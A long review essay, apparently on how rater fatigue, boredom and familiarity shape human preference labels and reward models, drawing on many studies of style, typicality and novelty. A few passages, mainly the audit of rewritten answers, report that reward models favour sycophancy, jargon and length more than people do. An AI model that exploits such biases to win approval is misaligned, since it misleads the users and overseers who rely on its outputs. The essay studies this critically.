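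|---|---|---|
| Adding major factual errors to a long correct answer | 66 | 270 |
| Halving the length of a correct answer | 121 | 133 |
| Adding major factual errors, average of long and short answers | 50 | 234 |
| Halving the length, average of all six kinds of answer | 93 | 154 |

In the first two rows, crowdworkers penalized errors a quarter as much as experts did but penalized brevity almost as much. On average, though, crowdworkers gave less weight to both features, as they would if some of their choices were random, but the weight on errors was lower by far more. Halving the length lowered an answer's rating 1.9 times as much as major errors did with crowdworkers, and 0.7 times as much with experts. As a result, crowdworkers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones (1,025 to 970), while experts rated the short correct answers higher (1,029 to 892).

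Wu and Aji did not study fatigue. Their experts and crowdworkers differed in education and perhaps in pace, since experts took about two minutes per comparison and the software let crowdworkers submit after 20 seconds. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their ratings are imprecise. Halving an answer's length also removes some of its content.

Knowledge also matters among specialists. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed cases in which a language model had judged an answer differently from them. Experts with deep knowledge of the topic and those with less both kept their own verdict 15% to 17% of the time. Those with less knowledge switched to the model's verdict more often, while those with deep knowledge tended to call the difference subjective. The experiment did not measure style, but it suggests that people who find checking harder rely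 more on what they are shown.

### Words that raters favour

Word choice is another cue that a skimming rater can pick up. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, asked whether human raters had taught chatbots to overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". They recruited 201 people in India to compare scientific abstracts that ChatGPT had written with and without these words. Across 607 usable ratings, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference could be due to chance. They seemed to dislike abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. The researchers suspected that forcing a chatbot to use particular words had also made some abstracts worse.

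In a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) studied words that a model generated itself. They compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after tuning that included training on human preferences. Both versions continued nearly 10,000 medical abstracts, and the researchers scored each word by how much more often the tuned version used it. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51 uses per million words.

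The tuned model then wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. Juzek and Ward kept those of 90 to 110 words and discarded any that contained notorious words such as "delve". For 30 of the abstracts, they paired a version containing many overused words with one containing few. The two sets averaged 105 and 104 words.

The researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters there. Each participant saw 20 of these pairs and five checks. The researchers excluded 187 people, of whom 158 had failed attention checks. They also dropped very fast ratings, with a cut-off of about 15 seconds for a pair with 1,500 characters. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, participants preferred the version rich in overused words by 52.4% to 47.6%.

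In the main statistical test, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance is below 1%. But the test treats every rating as independent, though each person gave about 19 and there were only 30 pairs. A further analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but it tests whether the preference differs from zero rather than from 50%, which would be an even split. Its published figures imply an uncertainty range of about 49% to 55%, which includes an even split. The evidence for a general preference is therefore weaker than the main test suggests.

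The preference also varied with which words were used. In pairs whose richer version contained "nuanced", participants chose that version 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. These averages imply that about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word. The "nuanced" pairs had the largest differences in overused vocabulary, so the preference did not simply grow with the amount of it. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out and put people off, as "delve" may have done. They had not planned this comparison and call for more data.

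Researchers have offered several explanations for raters' overall preference for the words chatbots overuse. Raters who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. Raters also tend to be young, and may favor these words because most were already becoming more common before chatbots existed. The words may also be more common in the varieties of English that raters speak, although the 2024 study searched samples of many national varieties and found no support for this. Of these, only skimming would make the preference stronger in a tired rater.

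The experiment cannot separate these explanations because Juzek and Ward did not vary fatigue or time pressure, or compare early ratings with late ones. Participants saw only 25 pairs, a short session compared with a day of commercial labelling. The exclusions also removed the people most likely to skim, as well as those clicking at random. In the earlier paper, Juzek and Ward conjectured that rushed and underpaid raters judge by words because words are quicker to assess than content. They added that researchers could not ethically recreate such conditions.

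### Taste, effort or no preference at all

Raters who care about style are not necessarily saving effort. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled pairs that raters disagreed on from two large sets of preference data and assigned one or more causes to each. Differences over the right amount of detail contributed to 38% of cases in one data set and 44% in the other, while errors in a response contributed to 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste and vague prompts, not from raters' mistakes.

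If disagreements over style reflect raters' differing tastes, much of style's influence on preference labels is legitimate, and opposing tastes partly cancel out. But Zhang and colleagues identified the causes of disagreement by examining the pairs, which can't distinguish a rater who likes long answers from one who skims and assumes the longer answer is better. They also acknowledge that errors can be hard to detect, so their count includes errors that divided raters but not those that everyone missed.

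Some labels may reflect no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, giving what political scientists call *non-attitudes*. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so their answers can change with the moment or the wording of the question.

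The researchers looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in PRISM, a data set in which people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated a standard friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another rated an accurate explanation of a geocaching rule 89 and later 15. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, such as one person's ratings of 87 and 54 for a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

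The 57% is a share of cases the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so it doesn't mean that most labels reflect no real preference. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of which exchanges could support a preference. They considered greetings too trivial, and classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of such generic content as non-attitudes. Raters also scored single responses, so some of the changes could be due to raters becoming more or less lenient.

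Inattention could explain the same results. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, and varied with content and wording. But raters who read just enough can pass such checks. Four of the 44 cases look like carelessness. In one, a rater scored a response that merely repeated the prompt at 47 points one time and 1 point another.

Inconsistent ratings can also shift an average. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, the less consistent half of raters gave ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of the difference may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

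None of this measures a pull towards style. Raters with no settled preference add only noise if they answer at random, but style has an advantage if they construct a preference from whatever is most noticeable, because noticing style takes no effort. PluriHarms contains some evidence that surface wording matters, though in requests rather than in competing responses. One rater scored two equivalent requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0. Across pairs of equivalent requests, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

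### Experiments with time pressure

Experimenters can use time pressure to reduce the effort people put into a choice. When people choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, they weigh the amount and the delay at slightly different moments. *Attribute latencies causally shape intertemporal decisions* used mouse movements to estimate when each began to influence the choice. Under time pressure, the gap widened for people who tended to consider the amount first, and they chose the larger, later payment more often than when they had unlimited time. Time pressure therefore changed the relative influence of amount and delay, rather than just making choices more random.

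Features that are easy to judge may start to influence raters before harder ones do. *Minding One's Reach (To Eat)* describes an experiment in which the taste of foods began to influence people's hand movements about 195 milliseconds before healthiness did. In a later experiment, showing calorie counts reduced taste's advantage, which suggests that making a hard feature easier to see can restore some of its influence. The comparison with preference labelling is loose, since checking a fact may take minutes instead of a fraction of a second.

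People in a hurry may also rely more on AI suggestions. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports a pathology experiment in which average reliance on AI advice was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, where 1 means full agreement with the advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports limited evidence that participants randomly assigned to work with an on-screen timer used some kinds of AI help differently from those without one. Both experiments studied how people use recommendations they could accept or reject, not how they respond to a confident tone or a neat layout.

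Evidence on whether effort improves accuracy when there is no deadline is mixed. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed labels that an AI system appeared to have suggested. Those who spent more time on the whole task were more accurate and missed fewer errors, though they also "corrected" more labels that were already right. But reviewers spent an average of 55 seconds on a label whether they got it right or wrong. They weren't assigned a pace, so those who took longer may simply have been better at the task.

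Parts of this argument rest on measurements. Raters leave parts of responses unread, and crowdworkers miss more errors in confident prose. Relative to how much they penalize brevity, crowdworkers also penalize errors less than better-qualified raters do. In other kinds of decision, hurry makes people rely more on whatever they process first. The claims that fatigue makes preference raters check less, and that style then influences their ratings more, are inferences.

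A direct test would randomly give some raters a tight deadline and show all raters pairs that differ only in content or only in style. With the weights from the worked example, hurried raters would pick the better content 60% of the time instead of 73%, whether or not the style weight had also fallen. On the style-only pairs, they would still pick the better style 55% of the time if only the content weight had fallen, but 52% if both had. Detecting that difference reliably would take more than 4,000 style-only choices from each group, about as many as Juzek and Ward collected in their whole experiment. Researchers would then have to repeat the test with rested and tired raters, because fatigue makes raters less willing to use the time they have, which is different from having less time.

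## When raters prefer the new and when the familiar

Tiredness can make style influence a rater more without changing which styles they like. Boredom might change their preferences, so that a rater who has read fifty tidy, upbeat answers starts to choose answers written differently. Psychologists have found that bored people seek novelty, but also that people come to like what they see often. The best evidence from preference data suggests that raters prefer familiar text.

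Part of the conflict comes from the word "new", which can mean that a response:

- uses *rare wording*, meaning wording that is unusual in the language as a whole, such as an unexpected metaphor;
- offers a *change* from what the rater has recently read;
- shows a *contrast* with the other response on the screen.

A blunt answer is a change for a rater who has just read fifty flowery ones, even if its wording is ordinary. But if both responses in a pair are blunt, the change favours neither, just as leniency towards both cancels out. Rare wording or a change in style can therefore affect the choice only when the two responses differ in that respect.

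### What bored people choose

The psychologists Shane Bench and Heather Lench argued in *On the Function of Boredom* (2013) that boredom pushes people towards other goals and experiences, even ones likely to feel bad. They later tested this in three experiments, which Dolan describes in *Boredom drives people to seek new experiences* (2025).

In the first, 55 college students looked at the same neutral images repeatedly, then rated how bored they were. They could continue with similar images or switch to new, unpleasant ones, such as cockroaches and dirty dishes. More than half switched, and the more bored they felt, the more likely they were to switch. A general tendency to boredom did not predict the choice, which suggests that the temporary state mattered more than the lasting trait. An earlier summary by Lench (2016), in *The Meaning of Boredom*, reports that bored participants chose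 new negative images even over familiar positive ones.

In Bench and Lench's first experiment, the unpleasant images were both newer and more intense than the alternative. In the second, they randomly assigned 150 people to a high-boredom or a low-boredom group. The high-boredom group looked at repeated neutral images for about 12 minutes, while the low-boredom group saw them briefly or not at all. Everyone then chose between two new sets of images, one unpleasant and one neutral. The bored group picked the unpleasant set more often and reported a stronger desire for novelty. Since both sets were new, their choice reflects a taste for more intense or emotionally different images, not just unseen ones.

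The third experiment bored 145 people with either pleasant or unpleasant images and then offered them four new sets: more pleasant, more unpleasant, neutral, and similar to what they had just seen. Over 70% chose a set that differed from the earlier images, but random choice would have produced 75% because three of the four sets differed. The direction of the switches is better evidence. People bored by pleasant images often chose unpleasant ones, and people bored by unpleasant images tended to choose pleasant ones.

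Bench told Dolan that "novel" here means emotionally different from the person's current state, not necessarily completely new. If the finding carries over to text, a rater bored by cheerful answers would lean towards a sober or blunt one, even if its wording were ordinary. The experiments give little reason to expect bored raters to prefer strange metaphors.

The experimental result may not apply to raters at all. Participants chose what to look at next, so their choice could relieve their boredom. A rater usually chooses between two responses already on the screen, and the next pair appears whichever one they choose. Rating is closer to the experiments when the chosen response continues a conversation, because the choice then affects what the rater reads next.

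Bored raters may also relieve their boredom by switching to other applications. Thomas and colleagues report that more than half of the workers on Microsoft's labelling platform used more than one application in any twelve-minute window, and they mention boredom and avoiding the wait for new tasks to load as likely reasons. In Texas A&M University's *Feeling bored?* (2025), Lench says that some people respond to boredom with focus and others with frustration or risky behaviour. Any effect on labels might therefore come from only some of the raters.

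### Random choices can look like a taste for novelty

Boredom may make people's choices less consistent without pushing them in any direction. In *Does boredom affect economic risk preferences?*, Pirla and Navarro-Martinez (2022) ran four experiments with more than 1,300 people to test the common belief that bored people take more financial risks. In one, 190 participants spent five minutes either spotting repeated digits or watching a nature documentary, then decided how much of a dollar to bet. The bored group bet 51 cents on average and the other group 55, a difference that could be due to chance. In another, 522 participants copied either five bibliographic references or one before making the same bet, and again boredom had no detectable effect.

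The researchers could rule out even a small increase in risk-taking on this task. One reason they discuss for the increase found in earlier studies is that people prone to boredom choose more randomly. If most people avoid a gamble when they are paying attention, random choices make gambling more common.

The same thing could happen in preference data. Suppose attentive raters pick the more unusual response 30% of the time. If bored raters have the same taste but choose at random on half the pairs, they will pick it 40% of the time. A researcher who saw this increase during a session might wrongly conclude that raters had begun to like novelty. But random choices alone can't raise the share above 50%. If bored raters picked the unusual response well over half the time, that would be much better evidence of a change in taste.

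The betting experiments don't rule out a preference for novelty in text. Pirla and Navarro-Martinez point out that small bets with known odds offer little excitement, so taking a risk may do little to relieve boredom.

A bored person may also hurry. In *Bored participants, biased data?*, Meier, Martarelli and Wolff surveyed 113 students and 419 paid online workers about taking part in research. Overall, 47% agreed that boredom affects their own behaviour or performance in studies, and 53% agreed that it alters the findings. These answers don't show how behaviour changes. The paper also describes an experiment in which boredom rose steadily during a ten-minute reaction-time task and bored participants responded on less evidence. A rater who did this would check less content, as a tired rater might, so style would have more influence on their choices even if they had not come to like unusual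 text more.

*In search of boredom* (Danckert and Elpidorou, 2023) reviews several theories of boredom and concludes that novelty-seeking explains only part of it. New situations can be boring if they are meaningless or overwhelming, and familiar tasks can be absorbing. The paper also discusses an experiment in which people sat alone with only their thoughts, and many chose to give themselves electric shocks that they had earlier said they would pay to avoid. They had already felt the shock before the experiment's thinking period, so it was hardly new to them.

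According to a rival theory in the same review, boredom signals what a person gives up by not doing something else. If so, a bored rater mainly wants the task to end and would favour whichever response is quicker to judge, often the more conventional one.

### How repetition increases liking

The *mere exposure effect* is the tendency to like something more after encountering it repeatedly. *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure* (Mrkva and Van Boven, 2020) refers to more than 100 experiments that have demonstrated it over more than 50 years. One explanation is that repetition makes things easier to process, which feels pleasant. Another is that people are wary of unfamiliar things until they learn through repetition that those things are harmless.

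Paid raters who judged search relevance for Bing gave higher scores to pages from websites they had already seen. Thomas and colleagues found that each earlier viewing of a site raised the score by about 0.5 points on the 100-point scale, so the fifth page from a site scored about 2 points higher than the first. The hourly rise in leniency does not explain this effect, because the number of viewings had almost no relationship with time in the session (a correlation of 0.02).

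Thomas and colleagues favour familiarity as the explanation, but there are others. Raters had to consider a page's authority, and they may have learned which sites were reliable. Good sites may also appear more often in search results. A model that gave each site its own baseline could separate the effect of a site's quality from the effect of seeing it repeatedly, but the researchers do not mention using one.

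Raters of model responses rarely see the same text twice, but they repeatedly see the same styles, such as a cheerful opening line or a bulleted layout. If repeated exposure to a style works like repeated exposure to a website, raters will gradually come to favour the usual style of the models in their batch. The effect would cancel out when both responses share that style, but it would put the newer style at a disadvantage when a developer compares an established model with one that writes differently.

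Mrkva and Van Boven found that relative exposure affects liking more than total exposure. When an item appeared nine times, participants liked it more if it was among the more frequently shown items than if it was among the less frequently shown. The total number of showings had no significant effect in that experiment. A comparison across older studies suggests the same pattern. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated Chinese characters shown nine times at 0.77 if other characters had appeared three times, but at −0.02 if others had appeared 243 times.

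Mrkva and Van Boven explain this by *salience*, or how much something stands out from its surroundings. Items shown often usually stand out, and people like them more as a result. But a new item can also stand out if it is the only one among many familiar items or follows a long run of the same thing. An unusual response in a monotonous batch meets both conditions.

Salience also makes opinions more extreme, so a response that stands out won't necessarily get a better rating. A rater might be more enthusiastic about a good unusual response and more irritated by a bad one. That could help explain why participants in Juzek and Ward's experiment favoured chatbot vocabulary in general but turned against abstracts containing "nuanced".

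### Measuring typicality bias

The most direct evidence that raters prefer familiar text comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*. They use *typicality bias* to mean favouring conventional text regardless of its correctness, and they blame it for much of the sameness in tuned models' output.

To measure how typical a response is, they use a *base model*, a language model that has learned to predict text but has had no tuning on human preferences. The model assigns a probability to each word or part of a word, given what comes before it. A response made up of probable words counts as typical. The researchers then assume that

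score = true usefulness + α × log-probability of the response + noise

where α is the typicality weight. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally useful responses gets the higher score.

They used HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt that had the same correctness rating, and estimated how strongly differences in average typicality per word predicted differences in helpfulness. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

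Suppose the words in response A are on average 2.7 times as probable as those in response B, a difference of one unit on the log scale. If the responses are otherwise equal, the Bradley–Terry model implies that A wins 64% of the time with a weight of 0.57 and 66% with a weight of 0.65. If the log difference is half as large, A wins 57% and 58% of the time, respectively.

Matching responses on correctness makes it less likely that typical responses win because they contain fewer errors. But the correctness ratings came from people, who miss mistakes, so responses with equal ratings may still differ in accuracy. They may also differ in completeness, relevance and clarity, which can properly affect how helpful a response is.

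Length is another possible explanation. Later words in a text are often easier to predict because the model has more context, so a longer response can have a higher average probability. If raters also like longer responses, as Wu and Aji's did, some of the preference for length will show up as a preference for typicality.

Improbable text is also often bad. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a paper about language models as judges, cites evidence that making a model choose less probable words increases incoherence more than it increases novelty. The paper adds that quality falls at both ends of the probability range. A single weight on typicality cannot represent that, because it treats every increase as equally good.

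As a rough calculation, suppose raters don't care about typicality, but some less typical responses have a flaw that makes them lose 90% of the time. About 35% of the less typical responses would need such a flaw to produce the whole effect, in which the more typical response wins 64% of pairs. That seems high for responses with matching correctness ratings, but a much smaller share could still account for part of the estimate.

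The estimate applies to wording that is rare in the language at large, because the base model's probabilities don't reflect what a particular rater has just read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues attribute the bias to mere exposure and ease of processing, but they did not measure raters' exposure to any style. They also estimated one average weight, without separating fresh raters from bored ones.

An average preference for typical responses is compatible with a minority of raters having the opposite taste. Suppose four-fifths of labels come from raters with a typicality weight of 0.8 and a fifth from bored raters with a weight of −0.4. When two responses differ by one unit of typicality, the first group picks the more typical one 69% of the time and the second group 40%. Together they pick it 63% of the time, which is close to the rate implied by the published weight of 0.57. The HelpSteer result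 therefore supports a general preference for typical text, but doesn't show whether boredom weakens or reverses it.

### Where familiarity wears out

Familiarity and boredom could both be at work if people first warm to a style and later tire of it. A 2017 meta-analysis of mere exposure, on which Mrkva and Van Boven draw, combined 268 curves from 81 articles. Liking tended to rise with repeated exposure and then fall, in the shape of an upside-down U. A simple formula for such a curve is

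liking = a × n − b × n²

where n is the number of exposures, a sets the initial rise and b sets how quickly further exposure wears the liking away. Liking peaks at n = a / 2b. The following invented example sets a at 0.5, to match the increase per viewing at Bing, and b at 0.005.

| Times the rater has seen the style | Liking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 8 |
| 50 | 12.5 |
| 80 | 8 |
| 100 | 0 |
| 120 | −12 |

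Liking peaks at 50 exposures and then falls, so a rater prefers a style seen 50 times to one seen 80 times. But the rater still prefers the style seen 80 times to a completely new one, and switches to preferring the new one only after 100 exposures to the old. If the curve applies to writing, a rater who tires of one style should turn first to another fairly familiar style and only much later to a completely new one.

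The Bing study gives an average increase per viewing, which cannot show whether raters' preference peaks and then falls as they see a site more often. The fall would also not be visible if most raters had seen most sites only a few times.

It is also uncertain whether the curve applies to preference labelling. In the meta-analysis, the rise and fall appeared for things people saw but not for things they heard. It appeared when exposures lasted less than ten seconds or more than a minute, and when participants gave their ratings after seeing everything. Preference raters instead judge as they go. At the reading speeds de Langis and colleagues measured, a 100-word response takes about half a minute, which falls between those two exposure ranges.

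An experiment could separate raters' desire for change from their liking for typical wording. The two conflict in most batches because models usually write conventionally, so an unusual response is also a change. Researchers could show the same pair of responses, one plain and one ornate, after a run of plain responses and after a run of ornate ones. If raters want a change, they will pick the plain response more often after the ornate run than after the plain run. They will pick the plain response less often after the ornate run if seeing a style repeatedly makes that style more appealing.

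### When both texts make sense

People often prefer novelty in writing when they can take the quality for granted. In *What Makes an Ideal Quote?*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a system that recommends quotations to writers and asked 100 people to compare its choices with those of existing systems. The participants included literature and language specialists, students and older people who read widely. For each short passage, they saw two quotations and picked the one they would use if they were writing the passage.

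The researchers had checked that both quotations suited the passage. Across 600 decisions, participants chose the more novel quotation 78% of the time and the other 17%, with no clear preference in the remaining 5%. But the new system also used a different method to find quotations that matched a passage's deeper meaning, so novelty may not explain the whole difference.

A second task separated novelty from fit more clearly. Participants filled a gap in a passage with one of three quotations, and chose as follows:

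| Quotation | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Fits well but is a cliché | 18% |
| Fits well and is unexpected | 67% |
| Is surprising but fits poorly | 15% |

A survey of 964 people found a similar order of priority. When two quotations fitted equally well, 58% leaned towards the less common one and 17% towards the common one. When the novel quotation was slightly forced and the other slightly clichéd, 12% leaned towards the novel one and 62% towards the cliché.

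Respondents' taste for novelty also depended on the kind of writing. On a scale from 1 (strong preference for common quotations) to 5 (strong preference for novel ones), they averaged 4.4 for fiction, 3.7 for business reports and 2.0 for medical information. This suggests that raters should be much more open to novelty when judging stories than when judging health advice.

The paper is inconsistent in places; for example, its detailed account of the pairwise test gives 100 judges, while its overview gives ten. People may also avoid clichés more in quotations than elsewhere, because an overused quotation reflects badly on the writer. Each participant made only a handful of pairwise choices, so their taste for novelty did not depend on boredom.

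These results are compatible with typicality bias because the unusual options were chosen differently. Human authors wrote the quotations and the researchers removed those that did not fit, while HelpSteer's less typical responses had passed no such check. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) show why such a check matters in *Death of the Novel(ty)*. They collected 8,618 judgments from 26 professional writers, who read passages of fiction closely and marked whether expressions were novel and whether they made sense.

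The researchers measured each expression's rarity by how uncommon its word sequences were in collections of trillions of words. About 9% of judgments on the rarest quarter of expressions classed them as creative, meaning both novel and sensible. Rarer expressions were less likely to make sense in context in passages by two open models, but rarity made no detectable difference in passages by human authors. A rater who marks down rare wording in a model's response may therefore be reacting to nonsense rather than novelty.

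Saakyan and colleagues also compared expert and crowd preferences. They had a language model count the novel expressions in pairs of texts, then tested whether the count predicted which text people preferred. A higher count multiplied a text's odds of winning by 1.88 among expert writers and by 1.24 among visitors to LMArena, a public site for comparing models, though the crowd result narrowly missed statistical significance. The crowd, but not the experts, also tended to reject texts in which the language model found more expressions that did not fit their context.

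The evidence is too weak to conclude that experts value novelty more than other people do. The experts compared imitations of famous authors by human writers with imitations of the same authors by language models, while the crowd compared texts by two models. Given the published margins of error, the gap between the two groups could also be due to chance. If the gap is real, experience could explain it, because professional writers have seen the conventional phrases many more times.

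### Why raters and users may diverge

Raters see a style more often than most users do. Fewer than 20 people produced the 2,000 to 3,000 weekly labels for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, so each judged an average of at least 100 to 150 pairs a week, or 200 to 300 responses. A user who asks a chatbot five questions a day would take six to nine weeks to read that many.

Raters could therefore tire of a style while it is still new to most users. If their labels favour a livelier alternative, users might find the resulting model odd at first. Conversely, a rater who judges only twenty pairs may enjoy a joke or a flourish that becomes irritating when it appears in every answer for months.

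Raters and users also read under different conditions. A rater sees two responses together, so small differences in style are easy to notice, while a user normally sees one and may never know a plainer version existed. Raters may also see several models' styles in a day, while a user who relies on one chatbot mainly sees one. Because how often people see a style relative to others affects how much they like it, reading the same number of responses could affect raters and users differently.

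Evidence on how people's taste for AI writing changes over time is lacking. The closest study is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026), in which 992 participants talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some chatbots used personal information from either earlier conversations or a survey, while others used none.

Repeated use did more than personalization to change how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed. First impressions therefore only partly predict what users will think even a few days later. But the researchers did not measure whether people grew fonder or more tired of the chatbot's writing style, and five days is too short to show what happens over months. A study of style would need to have the same users compare the same kinds of response at intervals, and record how much of each style they had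 read in between.

### Which preference is more likely

In ordinary preference labelling, raters are more likely to favour familiar text than novel text. Only the evidence for familiarity includes a large set of human judgments of model responses, and the Bing result shows a similar preference among working raters. The size of this preference is less certain than its direction, because the typicality weight partly reflects writing quality.

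Raters are most likely to prefer the novel response when the task is creative, both responses are sound and they have just read a lot of similar text. Boredom could strengthen this preference, but the evidence that it makes people favour novelty comes from studies of images, not comparisons of written responses. When content is hard to check or an unusual response might be wrong, as with medical advice, even a bored rater has good reason to choose the conventional one.

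## What audits of preference data show about rater state

If fatigue or boredom changes which styles raters choose, public preference data should contain traces of it. Auditors of such data have found that style predicts many choices, and that reward models often rely on style more than people do. But most auditors pool labels from the whole working day, which shows how strongly raters favour a style on average but not whether the preference grows as they work.

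### Rewritten answers that isolate style

Counting which answers win can't show whether raters liked a long answer for its length or its information. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, addressed this by having a language model rewrite answers. The model first strengthened one feature, such as jargon, while trying to change nothing else, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites because comparing a rewrite with the original would also pick up side effects of rewriting.

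One audit tested length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, people and models judged pairs of answers to 100 questions, and the human choice was the majority of three judgments. On average, reward models disagreed with the human choice on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was highest for vagueness and jargon, at over 50%, and lowest for lists, at about 15%.

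| Feature | How often reward models chose the version with more of it | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| List structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

Part of the 39.4% is probably noise in the human judgments, since even a model that always chose the better response would often conflict with a majority that is partly random. The study's agreement measure counts a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%, so three people flipping coins would average 75%. Agreement among the judges was 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy, although they could also vote for a tie, which lowers the score.

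Crowdworkers judged every feature except vagueness, which three of the researchers judged themselves. The crowdworkers had little chance to get tired, because each could complete at most three judgments per study. Each judgment took three to four minutes and required a written justification. They still strongly favoured lists, so raters can have a strong preference for a style even when fresh. They also disliked padding, so fresh raters don't reward every feature that makes an answer look thorough.

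Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 labelled pairs from the collection used to train all four reward models. When only one response contained a list, it was labelled the better response 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was labelled the better response 54.4% of the time. These labels came from several data sets, and the responses differed in many ways at once, so the lower figure for lists doesn't mean that working raters like lists less than the fresh judges did.

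On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between a feature and the choice averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models. People slightly disliked the features overall, while the models rewarded them. The researchers suspect that training exaggerated small imbalances in the labels, but they did not test this by retraining a model on balanced labels.

### Arena votes by place in the session

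Public voting sites, or arenas, provide much larger samples. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* covers votes from April to July 2025 and accompanies a release of 140,000 conversations. Partway through this period, the site began letting users continue a conversation after voting, with a new pair of models each time. It also began recording each vote's place in the conversation. About 70% of votes were the first in their session, and the longest session had 118 votes.

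Model rankings depended on whether LMArena included later votes in a session. Including them lowered the scores of every Gemini model and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, even after adjusting for style. Voters' tastes may change during a session, but the site also gives the winning response to the next two models as context. Gemini models did better in later rounds when the previous winner was also a Gemini model, so part of the change in scores probably came from the responses rather than the voters. People who keep voting may also differ from those who stop after one vote.

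LMArena also estimates style coefficients, which measure how much features such as length and formatting influence votes. These stayed fairly stable from month to month, but that doesn't rule out a change within sessions, because each month includes both early and late votes. LMArena breaks the coefficients down by type of prompt but not by position in the session, although its released data would allow this.

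### Features inside reward models

Other researchers look for style inside the reward model. A reward model represents each response as a long list of numbers with no obvious individual meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that re-expresses this list as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something recognizable.

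*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) used GPT-4o to describe the texts that activated each feature, then sorted the features by whether they rose or fell with human preference. Of the features that rose with preference, one responded to structured, analytical content in calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. The first combines a tidy layout with sound reasoning, so even an interpretable feature may not separate style from content.

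In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) instead chose attributes in advance, including length, confidence and sycophancy, and trained one feature to track each. For length, they used both natural differences between responses and versions that were deliberately lengthened or shortened. Each feature has a clear meaning, but the method can't discover style preferences that the researchers didn't think to include.

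Another test used pairs from the LMArena votes in which style favored one response and the voter chose the other. Five reward models agreed with the voter on 20% to 51% of these pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Most of these models therefore followed style where voters had chosen against it. The scores don't measure accuracy on ordinary pairs, because any model that uses style would do badly on pairs selected this way.

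### Why a preference for style doesn't reveal its cause

Suppose an audit finds that raters chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time. That rate might have held at every hour of the day, which would suggest a lasting taste, or it might have risen from 58% in the first half of their sessions to 73% in the second, which would suggest a change during work. The pooled labels would look the same in both cases.

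Examining the reward model doesn't reveal how raters' states affected their preferences, because the model learns only an average over those states. An auditor who finds that it gives lists higher scores therefore can't tell in which states raters preferred them.

Disagreement between raters also doesn't establish whether they were tired or bored. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that raters disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, two sets of preference data. Formatting contributed to 20% of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2. If one rater chooses a list and another a plain paragraph, they may have different lasting tastes, or one may have been at the end of a long session.

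### The study behind the 18.6% figure

Some inconsistency does push labels in one direction. Removing inconsistent raters from the PluriHarms data flips 18.6% of harm verdicts, as mentioned earlier. That result comes from *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The 100 raters scored how harmful requests were from 0 to 100 instead of choosing between responses, and the study did not examine response style.

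Three language models sorted the requests into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers kept only the themes on which all three agreed. They then calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater who had rated at least five requests in a theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of a random set of the same rater's scores

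If someone's scores for privacy requests have a variance of 400, and random sets of that person's scores have an average variance of 800, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 1 means the person's scores vary as much within a theme as across themes. Because each rater is compared with their own baseline, the ratio partly corrects for people who use only one end of the scale.

A rater who distinguishes sharply between requests on the same theme will look inconsistent on this ratio, which doesn't measure whether someone gives the same answer twice. Such requests can differ in how harmful they are, so careful raters should score them differently. On average, people gave 28 points to a request about how a school records grades and 51 to one about the personal details it keeps.

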